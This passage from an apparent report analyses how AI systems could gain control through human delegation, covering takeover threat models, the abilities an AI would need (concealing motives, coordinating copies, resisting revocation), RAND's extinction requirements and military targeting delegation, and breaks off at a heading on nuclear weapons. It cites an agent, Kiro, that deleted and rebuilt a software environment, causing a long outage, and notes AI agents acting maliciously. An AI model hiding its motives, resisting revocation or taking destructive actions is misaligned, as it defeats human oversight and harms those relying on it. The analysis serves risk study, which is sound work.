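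The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar point in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a response to Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that any individual has almost no bargaining power against the whole of society and would lose everything if everyone else colluded against them, but this hardly ever happens except to extreme criminals. Cowen sees no reason to think that AIs in China and America would collude either. He expects AI to be cheap and widely owned, and thinks "checks and balances forever" is by far the more likely outcome.

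Cowen's argument works better against *AI 2027*, in which rival AIs cooperate, than against the paper he was discussing, which doesn't depend on AIs colluding. A miner replaced by machines loses his bargaining power even if the machines don't coordinate.

The comparison with employees is helpful, but the reasons workers don't seize companies may not apply to AI. Workers have different interests from one another and can't be sure that others will join them. Most want to keep living in a society where people keep their property. Copies of one AI model may have the same goals and be good at predicting each other. Owners have sometimes lost everything to people who worked for them, as in Russia after 1917, though only after a war had broken the army and the state. Kokotajlo could fairly say that shareholders do rely on trust, and that they can do so safely because they spread it across millions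 of people who rarely agree.

### Why users might refuse to give up control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think businesses will have good reasons of their own to keep control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that people could prevent a loss of control either by stopping capable AI from gaining much power or by making sure that powerful AI has good goals. Many people who worry about superintelligence have little hope of the first and work on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about relying on alignment, but think people can limit an AI's power even as it becomes more capable.

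They argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using, and that organisations will test a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

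Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI systems without approving every action. They agree with the pessimists that requiring such approval usually fails, because the person starts approving everything without scrutiny or loses business to a rival who doesn't check. They prefer methods between full approval and no oversight, such as regular audits, limiting a system's access to what it needs, making its actions reversible, and automatic cut-offs like the loss limit that the third trading firm used. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision.

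Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and also became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, in large part because it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit that was notorious for lax safety. In social media, by contrast, TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is partly because it is hard to prove what harm a feed has done, whereas a car crash is easy to trace to the company that made the car.

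A gradual loss of human influence would be much more like the harm from social media. If an AI adviser slowly made a ministry less responsive to citizens, no customer would demand a refund. The commercial argument is therefore good evidence that companies will prevent obvious accidents, but weak evidence that they will preserve people's influence over society.

Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They admit that chess is an exception, since a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. AI research would become another exception if AI could replace the best human researchers. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues expect this to happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Cotra warned that a system that behaves well only until it has enough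 power would also pass tests on minor work. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. Their analysis excludes military AI, where Hendrycks and colleagues and *AI 2027* place some of the strongest pressure to delegate.

Their view also allows a lot of delegation. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. Kokotajlo would call that a decision handoff, even if the executives could still overrule the AI.

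Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) acknowledges that many readers accept their economics but not their views on safety. They explain that slow adoption limits how quickly AI replaces workers, because companies have to build products and reorganise around them. It does nothing to stop an attacker, who can skip those steps. By the same reasoning, slow adoption should delay a handover, since an organisation that takes ten years to replace its software can't hand its decisions to AI in one year.

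### Power that takes nothing from anyone

Bales finds a gap in the takeover argument by distinguishing *power to* do things from *power over* other people. If one person has illegitimate power over another, the other person has lost something. But a researcher who invents a cure for cancer gains wealth, and with it the power to do many things, while the patients gain power too. The claim that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek power is about power to do things, so it doesn't follow that people would lose power.

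An AI that uses power might harm people, because using power changes the world they live in. It could steal resources, or use up land and minerals that people need. How much it took would depend on its goals. A trading system that only has to give advice on one share within the next minute needs very little, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, can always use more. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will develop goals that broad.

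An AI that wanted something from people might do better to trade for it. War harms even the winner, and countries can often get what they want from each other with smaller losses through trade. People would also fight back, using whatever AI they still controlled, and could ally with some AI systems against others. Trade may make conflict less likely, because both sides would lose by disrupting it. Bales cites research suggesting that this works better between two countries than among many, since a country with plenty of trading partners loses less by falling out with one. If so, trade would be most reassuring if there were only one advanced AI, whereas alliances require several. Trade can also be a way to gain power over people, as critics say of China's foreign infrastructure loans.

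Bales adds that an AI might only have reason to dominate people if its abilities fell within a middle range, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI couldn't dominate people, and a stronger one would gain little by it, since it could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from them. He isn't sure that any system would fall in this range. If AI improves gradually, it might pass through the range and dominate people only for a while.

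Delegation could widen the range of ability in which an AI can overpower people but still needs them. An AI that people had put in charge of an army would need less ability to overpower them, and it might still depend on them to repair the power lines. Bales notes that a system might be strong in the ways that help it seize power and weak in others. An AI that didn't need people could still take the resources they live on without trying to dominate them, much as people rarely try to dominate the animals in a forest they are clearing.

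Bales doesn't think the case for takeover is established. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, and he considers the existing arguments for the most extreme outcomes speculative. But he agrees that if Bostrom and Yudkowsky's assumptions are true, the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong.

### Giving up control on purpose

Davidson also asks whether handing decisions to an aligned AI would be bad at all. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. An aligned AI could deal with difficult problems better, and people might get more of what they wanted by leaving decisions to it. He thinks not handing over control could be a grave mistake, and compares letting humans decide in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

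Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* explains why an honest and obedient AI might still be the wrong one to put in charge. A charity's board could be right to reject a candidate for chief executive who would never lie to it and would resign if asked, because the candidate might have a different philosophy or take risks that the board wouldn't. A reader added that the AI would also have to be wise about questions whose answers nobody can easily check, and really be trying to get them right. The reader thought meeting these requirements might be harder than making sure the AI didn't want power.

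*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay for the research group Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, goes much further. It argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with rapid change. The essay also says they should keep thinking about ethics and change their minds when they find good reasons. Bentham's Bulldog fears locking in the moral views of the twenty-first century, since nearly every past society did things that now look monstrous.

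The essay sets demanding conditions for delegating control. People should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs should be excellent at moral philosophy, have stable preferences, and not want to make their current values permanent. They should do well at less important jobs, such as running a company, before they run anything larger. For a time, people should make the big decisions with AI advice. To prevent one company from building an AI that serves itself, governments could require leading models from several companies to agree on a plan.

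Bentham's Bulldog rejects the compromise of letting people keep a veto, comparing it to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But everyone agrees on what it means to win at chess, and the beginner can see whether Carlsen has won. People disagree about what a good society is, and a wise decision may look just like a bad one for decades. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we should first establish that the AIs are good philosophers and then rely on them. That only helps if people can recognise philosophy that is better than their own.

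The essay gives several answers to the worry that handing over control would disenfranchise humans. Voters already let representatives decide for them, and few people object that children can't vote. Most future minds might be digital, and if they can suffer, ignoring them would disenfranchise far more beings than handing over control would. Humans could hand over control by giving these minds political rights, and the minds would gradually gain it through their numbers. Humans could also keep the solar system and let AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

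Voters can remove their representatives, though, and children grow up to vote, whereas humans who had become a tiny minority of the electorate could neither vote out those in power nor expect to gain a say later. Bales would count even the division of space as disenfranchisement, because humanity would have no say in most of what civilisation did, even if its own part was pleasant. He allows that such a society might be just once it existed, if the AIs had moral status and had more influence because there were more of them, but that doesn't mean people should want to create it.

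Some supporters of a handover imagine it as temporary. AIs might take charge to end an arms race or deal with a dangerous rival system, then return control when they had finished. They might also return it because they concluded that people had handed over power too early, or because they could only go further by becoming more capable and couldn't be sure of staying trustworthy if they did. In principle, even a misaligned AI could be honest enough to admit its misalignment and step down. These possibilities are a good reason to keep human institutions running during a handover but a poor reason to risk one, since the AIs most likely to return power are the ones that people least need to take it from.

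### Whether people could really consent

People might agree to a handover and still have grounds to complain about it later. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes, in a discussion of computing, how consent goes wrong when the person giving it has less power or information than the other side, or has no practical choice. Odia Kane (*Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, 2026) thinks people are adopting AI because they fear being left behind, with little idea where it will take them. Kane looks to medical and social research for guidance, where scientists are expected to get participants' informed consent.

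Both write about much smaller decisions than handing over a government, but a government could face the same problems. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee faces both problems when it gives Agent-5 more authority, since it fears China and sees only what Agent-5 lets it see.

Consent given under pressure can still be valid. A patient who agrees to an operation because she would otherwise die has still consented, as long as the surgeon didn't deliberately make her ill. Her consent can be valid even if she doesn't understand surgery, because she can get a second opinion and sue if the surgeon is negligent. So a country that handed its defence to AI because its neighbours had done so might be making a legitimate choice. The choice would look much less legitimate if the company selling the AI had exaggerated the threat, or if every second opinion came from a copy of the same model.

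The patient also agrees to only one operation, while a permanent handover would be closer to agreeing to anything the surgeon might ever want to do. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because doing so uses freedom to abolish it. A handover would also bind other people, including those who voted against it and those not yet born. Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts this worry and proposes that an early handover include a legal process for humans to take back control.

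A supporter could reply that nobody alive consented to most existing constitutions either. Some philosophers base political authority on something other than consent, including Joseph Raz, who argued that an authority can be legitimate if people act on the reasons that apply to them better by following it than by deciding for themselves. A wise and benevolent AI might pass that test more easily than any government has.

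Philip Pettit's account of freedom counts against this view. Pettit holds that someone is dominated if another party could interfere with them at will, even if it never does. By that standard, people who had given AI systems irrevocable control of their armies and economies would be dominated from the first day, however well the systems treated them. Bales finds it plausible that AI systems with that much power would dominate people in this sense, at least if nothing obliged the systems to consider human interests.

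## What an AI would still need to be able to do

When people give an AI system control, they spare it some of the work of gaining power. An AI that already runs a country's power stations doesn't have to break into them. It may still need other abilities, and which ones depends on how people lose control.

The table compares three cases. In a conflict, the AI starts with little and defeats people who are trying to stop it. In a handover alone, people lose control because they have delegated so much, even though no AI wants power. In a handover followed by seizure, an AI uses what people gave it to stop them from taking control back.

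| Does an AI need this ability? | Conflict | Handover alone | Handover, then seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing work well enough that people adopt it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acting across many systems | Yes, by breaking in | Yes, but many separate AIs can do it between them | Yes, mostly with access that people granted |
| Coordinating with copies or rival AIs | Yes, unless one AI is far ahead of everybody | No | Yes, unless people gave one AI enough by itself |
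| Concealment | Yes, of its motives and its actions | No | Yes, mainly of its motives |
| Resisting revocation | Yes | No, if people can't or won't take control back | Yes |
| Running the physical economy without people | Only if it kills its workers or they refuse to work | Yes, before people lose all their leverage | Only if it kills its workers or they refuse to work |

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) has a similar list. It reports the judgement of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own. Access is the only item on its list that people can grant, though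 they can also make oversight easier to evade by doing less of it.

### Being good at the job

An AI that ran on stolen servers and was brilliant at hacking could win a conflict without being useful to anyone else. To be handed control, an AI must do good work, but people judge that work one job at a time. An AI that is poor at chemistry can still run a tax office, and it only has to be better value than the staff or software it replaces. This is far easier than outdoing the rest of civilisation combined, as Bostrom's "superpowers" require.

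However, people demand more of an AI before trusting it with higher-stakes work. A bank might let an AI answer customers' questions years before it lets the AI approve large loans, and an army might wait longer still before giving an AI command of missiles. So people would hand over decisive power only if they trusted AI with the jobs where mistakes do the most harm. They might do that because the AI had become very reliable, or because a rival had already handed such jobs to AI.

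An AI that has been handed wide access also needs to know how to use that access to seize power. Suppose one system runs a country's electricity, telephones and railways, and does each job well. It would have to use all three for a purpose nobody had trained it for. Its normal work would have given it little practice at fighting, and it couldn't rehearse. If it cut the electricity to an army base, it might also cut off the telephone masts it was using to send orders, or its own data centre. People who plan wars make mistakes like this even after years of exercises.

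### Acting together and staying hidden

As Kulveit and colleagues argue, separate AIs can weaken people's influence without coordinating. But for them to seize power, one AI has to act first and the others have to follow.

There may not be many different AIs to coordinate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied 88 per cent of the language models that businesses rented over the internet in late 2025. But even copies of one model would have to agree on when to start. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 1 per cent chance of acting too early, the chance that none did would be about 0.004 per cent. The real risks wouldn't be independent, since copies may well make the same mistakes, but a single early attempt could alert everybody.

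Carlsmith is more hopeful about stopping any one AI from gaining a decisive lead than about stopping AIs with different values from taking over together. His worry about a joint takeover becomes more serious if people hand control to several AIs and rely on them to monitor each other.

Being handed control would make some kinds of concealment easier for an AI. An escaped AI would have to hide its servers, its money and any factory it built. An AI in charge of a country's industry could build the factory openly and would only have to hide what it eventually meant to do with it. But hiding its motives could be harder, because its owners can read its records, question separate copies and compare their answers, and retrain it if they dislike what they find. They couldn't retrain an escaped AI that they were unable to locate. How well an installed AI could hide its motives therefore depends a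 great deal on whether its owners carry out these checks.

### Keeping control and doing without people

An AI that people are trying to remove has to survive the attempt. An escaped AI could do this by copying itself to new servers, but one that had seized control of a power company would also have to keep control of the power stations. It would have to stop the machinery from responding to its legal owners, and deal with engineers who could open a breaker by hand.

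An AI that is simply handed control might not need to be able to defend it. MIRI's essay predicts that people will argue about whether to take control back until it is too late. If that is right, their failure to agree would be enough to keep the AI in control.

Running the physical economy is the hardest of these abilities, and Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will manage it. An AI could rule without it for as long as people kept working. But being handed control could help the AI gain this ability, because companies have their own reasons to automate mines and factories. MIRI's essay suggests that an AI running important infrastructure could at least use it to set up its own power supply and supply chains, outside human supervision. In a paper on robots and advanced AI, RAND, an American research organisation, raises the possibility that hostile AI could one day control millions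 of robots after just a software update. People would already have built, sold and charged the robots. RAND also thinks that robots will do more good than harm in most settings, and that existing safety practices could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly.

### How a larger share makes up for less skill

A simple calculation illustrates how much a handover could change the outcome of a conflict. The numbers are invented. Suppose that AIs command a share *h* of the resources that would decide the conflict, such as weapons, factories and computers, and that people command the rest. AIs use each unit of these resources *q* times as effectively as people do. The AIs' strength is then *q* × *h* and the humans' strength is 1 − *h*, so the AIs prevail when:

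*q* > (1 − *h*) ÷ *h*

If AIs command 1 per cent of the resources, they have to be more than 99 times as effective as people at using them to win. At 10 per cent they have to be more than 9 times as effective, at 50 per cent only slightly more effective, and at 80 per cent just over a quarter as effective. Yudkowsky and most of his critics are arguing about how effective AIs would be (*q*), while writers who expect a handover are mainly making a claim about the share of resources AIs would command (*h*).

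This assumes that everything people delegated keeps obeying the AIs. Suppose instead that people revoke control, and only a fraction *r* of the delegated assets goes on obeying the AIs while the rest returns to humans. The AIs now have *r* × *h*, so the condition becomes:

*q* > (1 − *rh*) ÷ *rh*

If AIs control half of the resources and keep a fifth of that half, they have 10 per cent of the total, and the threshold rises from 1 back to 9. So a country that delegated half its economy but could reclaim four-fifths of it would be about as safe as one that delegated a tenth and could reclaim nothing.

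People might also stop an asset from obeying the AIs but be unable to use it themselves, perhaps because nobody remembers how. The last column of this table shows the threshold if people can't use any of the assets they reclaim.

| Share delegated to AIs | AIs keep all of it | AIs keep a fifth, people regain the rest | AIs keep a fifth, the rest stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 499 | 495 |
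| 10% | 9 | 49 | 45 |
| 50% | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 5.25 | 1.25 |

Whether people can operate what they reclaim hardly matters when they have delegated little, but when they have delegated 80 per cent, losing that skill cuts the advantage AIs need from more than five times to little more than parity. Staff who can still run the grid by hand would therefore matter much more in a heavily automated country than they do today.

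Among other simplifications, the calculation treats every unit of resources as equally important, although some are chokepoints. An AI with 1 per cent of a country's assets might paralyse the country if that 1 per cent included the payment system. Chokepoints can also help people, if people keep control of the electricity that the AI's data centres use.

It also treats AIs as a single side. If five rival AIs each held 10 per cent of resources and people held the rest, an AI that tried to seize power would need to be more than five times as effective as people if the other four stayed out, and more than nine times if the other four helped the humans and were only as effective as people. It also adds together resources as different as tanks and hospitals. Effectiveness varies by task too, and an AI might be 100 times better than people at finding flaws in software but unable to repair a transformer.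 Finally, it leaves out surprise and the chance that both sides lose.

Finally, *h* and *q* probably rise together, since people mostly delegate to systems that do the job well. An AI that commanded half the economy would likely have a *q* above 1 in much of its normal work, though not necessarily in a fight.

### RAND's list for killing everyone

RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines whether AI could kill every human being, a more extreme goal than takeover, and what it would need to do so. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, explains that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. The team then tried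 to disprove this hypothesis, considering only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

They looked at three methods:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. Some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI would then have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't rule this out.
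- **Heating the planet.** Ordinary carbon emissions wouldn't be enough. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases would, and that is less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year. It was unclear to the team how AI would bring this about.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause but not impossible. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists what the report says the AI would need in every scenario. It would need the objective of causing extinction and the ability to integrate with key "cyber-physical systems", to operate without human maintainers, and to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection. Cyber-physical systems are computer-controlled machinery. Examples in another RAND publication include robots, drones and the controls of water and power supplies.

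People could supply the second item directly, by connecting AI to the machinery. One of the three routes to nuclear use that the team considered begins this way, when a government deliberately brings AI into its decision-making. People could supply the third item only slowly, by building an economy that runs without them. The team expects that the infrastructure AI currently depends on would shut down if enough people died.

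The fourth item would still apply, but in a different form. An AI in charge of the chemical industry wouldn't have to trick anyone into letting it make chemicals, but it would still have to explain why it was making hundreds of megatons of a greenhouse gas, or hide that it was doing so. Hiding it would be hard if anyone outside the AI's control was measuring the atmosphere.

Being handed control wouldn't give an AI the objective of killing people, though a malicious person could. Vermeer thinks somebody might also unintentionally create an AI that meets all four requirements. But an AI could seek lasting power without aiming to kill anyone.

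*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, argues that takeover is easier to achieve than extinction because conquerors seldom kill everyone whose territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. One reader objected that RAND had deliberately limited its question to extinction. A reply in the discussion was that an AI in control of a population could kill it later by simple means and would have no reason to hurry.

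The Dutch example is helpful but makes conquest look too easy. The figure leaves out the soldiers who died in five days of fighting, and the German army was already in the country and could threaten to bomb other cities. An AI would need an equally frightening threat. The occupation also depended on Dutch officials, most of whom stayed in their jobs and kept the country running. That fits the view that a ruler can manage without the third item on RAND's list as long as people keep working.

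### When trying would make sense for an AI

An AI that could take over might not try. Carlsmith's framework for AI power-seeking lists three kinds of conditions that an AI must meet before trying to take over would be rational.

To take over, an AI has to make plans, act on them consistently, and understand the world well enough to notice plans that involve taking over. People often don't act consistently on their own plans, as when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. The AI must also care about what happens in the world, and over a long enough period for a takeover to pay off. Taking over the world doesn't help somebody who wants coffee within five minutes if the takeover would take longer than that.

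Lastly, the AI's incentives have to favor attempting a takeover. Carlsmith breaks these into five factors: how likely the attempt is to succeed, how much the AI would value having taken over, how bad failure would be for it, how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way, and how good its best peaceful alternative is.

Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Let a successful takeover be worth 100 to the AI and a failed one 0. If *B* is the value of its best peaceful alternative, *C* is how strongly it objects to the acts involved, and *p* is its chance of success, then trying makes sense when:

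100 × *p* − *C* > *B*

Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume in their arguments that an AI could take over very easily, by many different methods. That makes *p* almost 100 per cent. It also makes *C* small, because an AI with so many methods can usually find one that it doesn't object to. Almost any AI that would prefer to be in charge then has a reason to try. Bostrom's example is an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. That makes sense only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI.

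Carlsmith's main point is that the argument becomes much less simple when takeover is difficult. Suppose an AI in a laboratory has a peaceful alternative worth 20 and an objection to taking over worth 10. It should try to take over only if its chance of success is above 30 per cent, so it should behave if the chance is 1 per cent.

Now suppose people put the same AI in charge of their army and power stations, which raises its chance of successfully taking over to 90 per cent. The handover also improves its peaceful alternative, because it now has many resources for its own aims. If that alternative is worth 60, the AI needs a 70 per cent chance of success, so it should try to take over. If the alternative is worth 85, it needs a 95 per cent chance, so it should go on behaving. A handover therefore makes takeover easier but can also make it less attractive, and the larger effect depends on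 what the AI wants. An AI that wanted as much as possible of something would hardly ever be satisfied with a share.

The handover affects the other conditions too. An AI that already held the key positions could take over faster, so it would need less patience. People would also give it longer tasks, such as making a profit over ten years, and it may learn from these to care about the distant future. Failure might have milder consequences for it if its owners couldn't manage without it.

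An AI that depends on what people gave it has fewer ways to take over than the one Yudkowsky describes. If its only realistic method is to turn the army on civilians, even crude training to refuse might be enough to prevent a takeover. A far more capable AI could look for a method that its training hadn't covered. So if their training works at all, developers have a better chance of stopping an AI that relies on a handover than one that has many other ways to win.

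Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments still deserve attention because people may one day build AIs that can take over easily. He also notes that an AI might start by seeking only a little more freedom or money, as many ambitious people do, although human rebellions are more often all-or-nothing.

### Losing control to weaker systems

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Ze Shen Chin, Maurice Chiodo and colleagues approach the question from the human side. They think most writers on loss of control never say what control is. For example, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an AI adequately. Chin and colleagues instead ask whether people can still get what they want. A farmer with a good harvest, for instance, will still go hungry if he can't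 cook.

They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable, and to achieve them reliably. The goal must also depend on somebody's efforts. Nobody controls the sunrise just by wanting it to happen. Whoever sets the goals, which could be a person, a company or a whole species, needs four things:

1. They can choose goals and change them later.
2. They have a working control loop, which means that they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and then do it.
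3. They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Aguirre used in his comparison of the fern and General Motors.
4. The people and machines they rely on have goals that fit well enough with their own.

Control in this sense is relative to who holds it and at what level. A delivery company that loses a lorry can send another one, so it loses control of the lorry but not of the delivery. If the driver steals the goods, control passes from the company to the driver.

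AI can damage any of the four without being very intelligent. In December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt a software environment at Amazon's cloud-computing business, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Courts could lose control because faking evidence with AI takes little effort and checking it takes a lot. People would then lose control without any AI gaining it, because a flood of forgeries doesn't put an AI in charge of the justice system. Chin and his colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and that in some cases it already has.

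This conclusion follows quite easily from the definition. They accept that people lose control all the time, for instance when someone misses a train or a government loses an election. Showing that weak AI can cause a loss of control is therefore little evidence about whether it could cause one that matters for civilisation. They think the important question is whether people can recover, and they compare systems where failures die down with systems where failures grow.

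Most of their examples are clearly not takeovers. Amazon got its service back, and Kiro gained no lasting power over anyone. In the courts example, there is no one who could have taken over. The grid company whose staff have forgotten how to run the breakers is closer, because an AI does hold the power and people may be unable to recover it. But if they never ask for it back, they have lost control in Chin's sense without any takeover. That distinction would be little comfort to somebody who cares mainly about whether people shape their own future, because people could lose that to a system that was never able to win a conflict and never had the goal of fighting one.

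The four requirements also help in judging a handover, because people might keep some of them and lose others. A government whose AI adviser chooses what to show it has lost part of its ability to sense what is happening, even if it still makes every decision. One that sees everything but has dismissed the engineers has lost the ability to act. What an AI must be able to do then depends partly on what people can no longer do for themselves.

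### What the argument now assumes about people

Handover answers the objections that an AI has no hands, no money and no way off a closed network, because people can supply all of these. It also means an AI wouldn't have to be as much better than people as it would to win a conflict. It doesn't answer Thorstad's objection that an AI may have no wish to disempower anyone. To seize power, AIs would still have to act together unless one of them held enough control alone, and human workers would keep some leverage until machines could replace them.

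In exchange, the argument for a handover followed by seizure needs some new premises about what people will do:

- They delegate the things that would decide a conflict, such as weapons, electricity and communications. Delegating a great deal of paperwork isn't enough.
- They give these things to one AI, or to several that would side with each other.
- They do this before they can tell whether the AI is misaligned, or they go ahead in spite of warnings.
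- They let their means of taking control back decay, or they don't use them in time.

Each of these could turn out to be false. An army could keep AI out of its chain of command, or a government could require its power stations and weapons to use AI from different suppliers. A company could pay some staff to run the plant by hand for one week a year. People can change all of these things, unlike the laws of physics that limit what a superintelligence could build.

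One cause, such as an arms race, could make all four true at once, since a country in a hurry would be likely to delegate its weapons, use its single best system, ignore warnings and cut its spare staff. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent could therefore give too low a figure. If each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, multiplying would give about 6 per cent for all four, when the actual chance could be close to 50 per cent.

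A handover without any seizure needs less. People would only have to delegate most of what matters and then fail to take it back.

Being handed control is another way for the capability premise to be true, so someone who doubts that an AI could win a conflict from a laboratory should think the premise somewhat more likely after considering handover. How much more likely depends on the premises about people. Those premises are easier to check than claims about superintelligence, because companies, armies and governments are already deciding what to delegate to AI.

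## How much control people have delegated so far

By December 2026, people had given AI systems a lot of work but little sole authority over anything that would decide a conflict. AI proposes targets to armies, shops for consumers, controls the cooling in data centres and does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. Usually a person approves what the AI does or can stop it. The evidence on how carefully people use that power is mixed, and some of it is worrying.

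### Choosing targets in Gaza and Iran

Israel's army has used several AI systems in Gaza. Arab News reports that the systems search surveillance feeds, communications data and older databases, then propose targets and recommend weapons and times to strike. An officer decides whether to approve the recommendations. Analysts had reportedly needed a whole year to find about 50 targets, but with the systems' help they could find up to 100 in a single day.

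People disagree about how much thought operators gave to approving targets. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, a campaigner's case for legal limits on military AI, says operators spent only seconds verifying a target. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of this were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender, a system that helped generate targets, reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

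That would still be a kind of delegation. A commander decides once to accept a list that may be wrong about one person in twenty, and the software then largely determines who is on it.

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit used it before 2026 to do with 20 people the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that his forces used AI tools but said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

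Hehir notes that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days, or one every 86 seconds. We can't judge from this rate whether Cooper is right, because people could still have checked every target. Fifty officers each working 12 hours a day could have spent 36 minutes on each one, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war. It would be more useful to know how often commanders rejected a target that the software had proposed.

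Outsiders may find it hard to learn how much control militaries have delegated to AI. An American strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab killed at least 168 people, most of them children, and the United States has not disclosed whether AI played a part. Hehir writes that when asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024, the US defense department said it could not determine whether its forces had used AI, so it could not say how much it had delegated in those strikes.

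The smaller staff matters even if an officer really considers every strike, because when an army needs 2,000 people to find its targets, any of them might object. Kulveit and his colleagues expect that states will become less accountable to people as they need fewer of them. This could begin while AI is still only giving advice.

### What American policy allows

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to control a weapon in real time. It also sets out how officials approve autonomous weapons, rather than banning them.

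On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone that hits them. If only the drone counts, software could propose a thousand targets a day for people to approve without counting as an autonomous weapon.

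The US military's targeting manual describes current practice as a human initiating each action and predicts a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Bloomberg reporters read an unpublished version approved in April 2026. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems, although relying on AI exclusively would raise serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

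So the manual is good evidence of what American planners expect, but weak evidence of what they have delegated. Their reason for delegating more is the one Hendrycks and his colleagues gave, that the other side may do it first. The department is also reorganising around autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo two months later set deadlines for the next steps.

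Some people are trying to limit how much control is delegated. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons because it thought the models weren't reliable enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside such a weapon. Members of the House of Representatives want the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon was preventing adversaries from tricking its weapons into hitting civilians or friendly forces. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that would ban some autonomous weapons and require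 human supervision of the rest. The text isn't binding, and the United States and Russia oppose negotiating a binding treaty.

### Nuclear weapons

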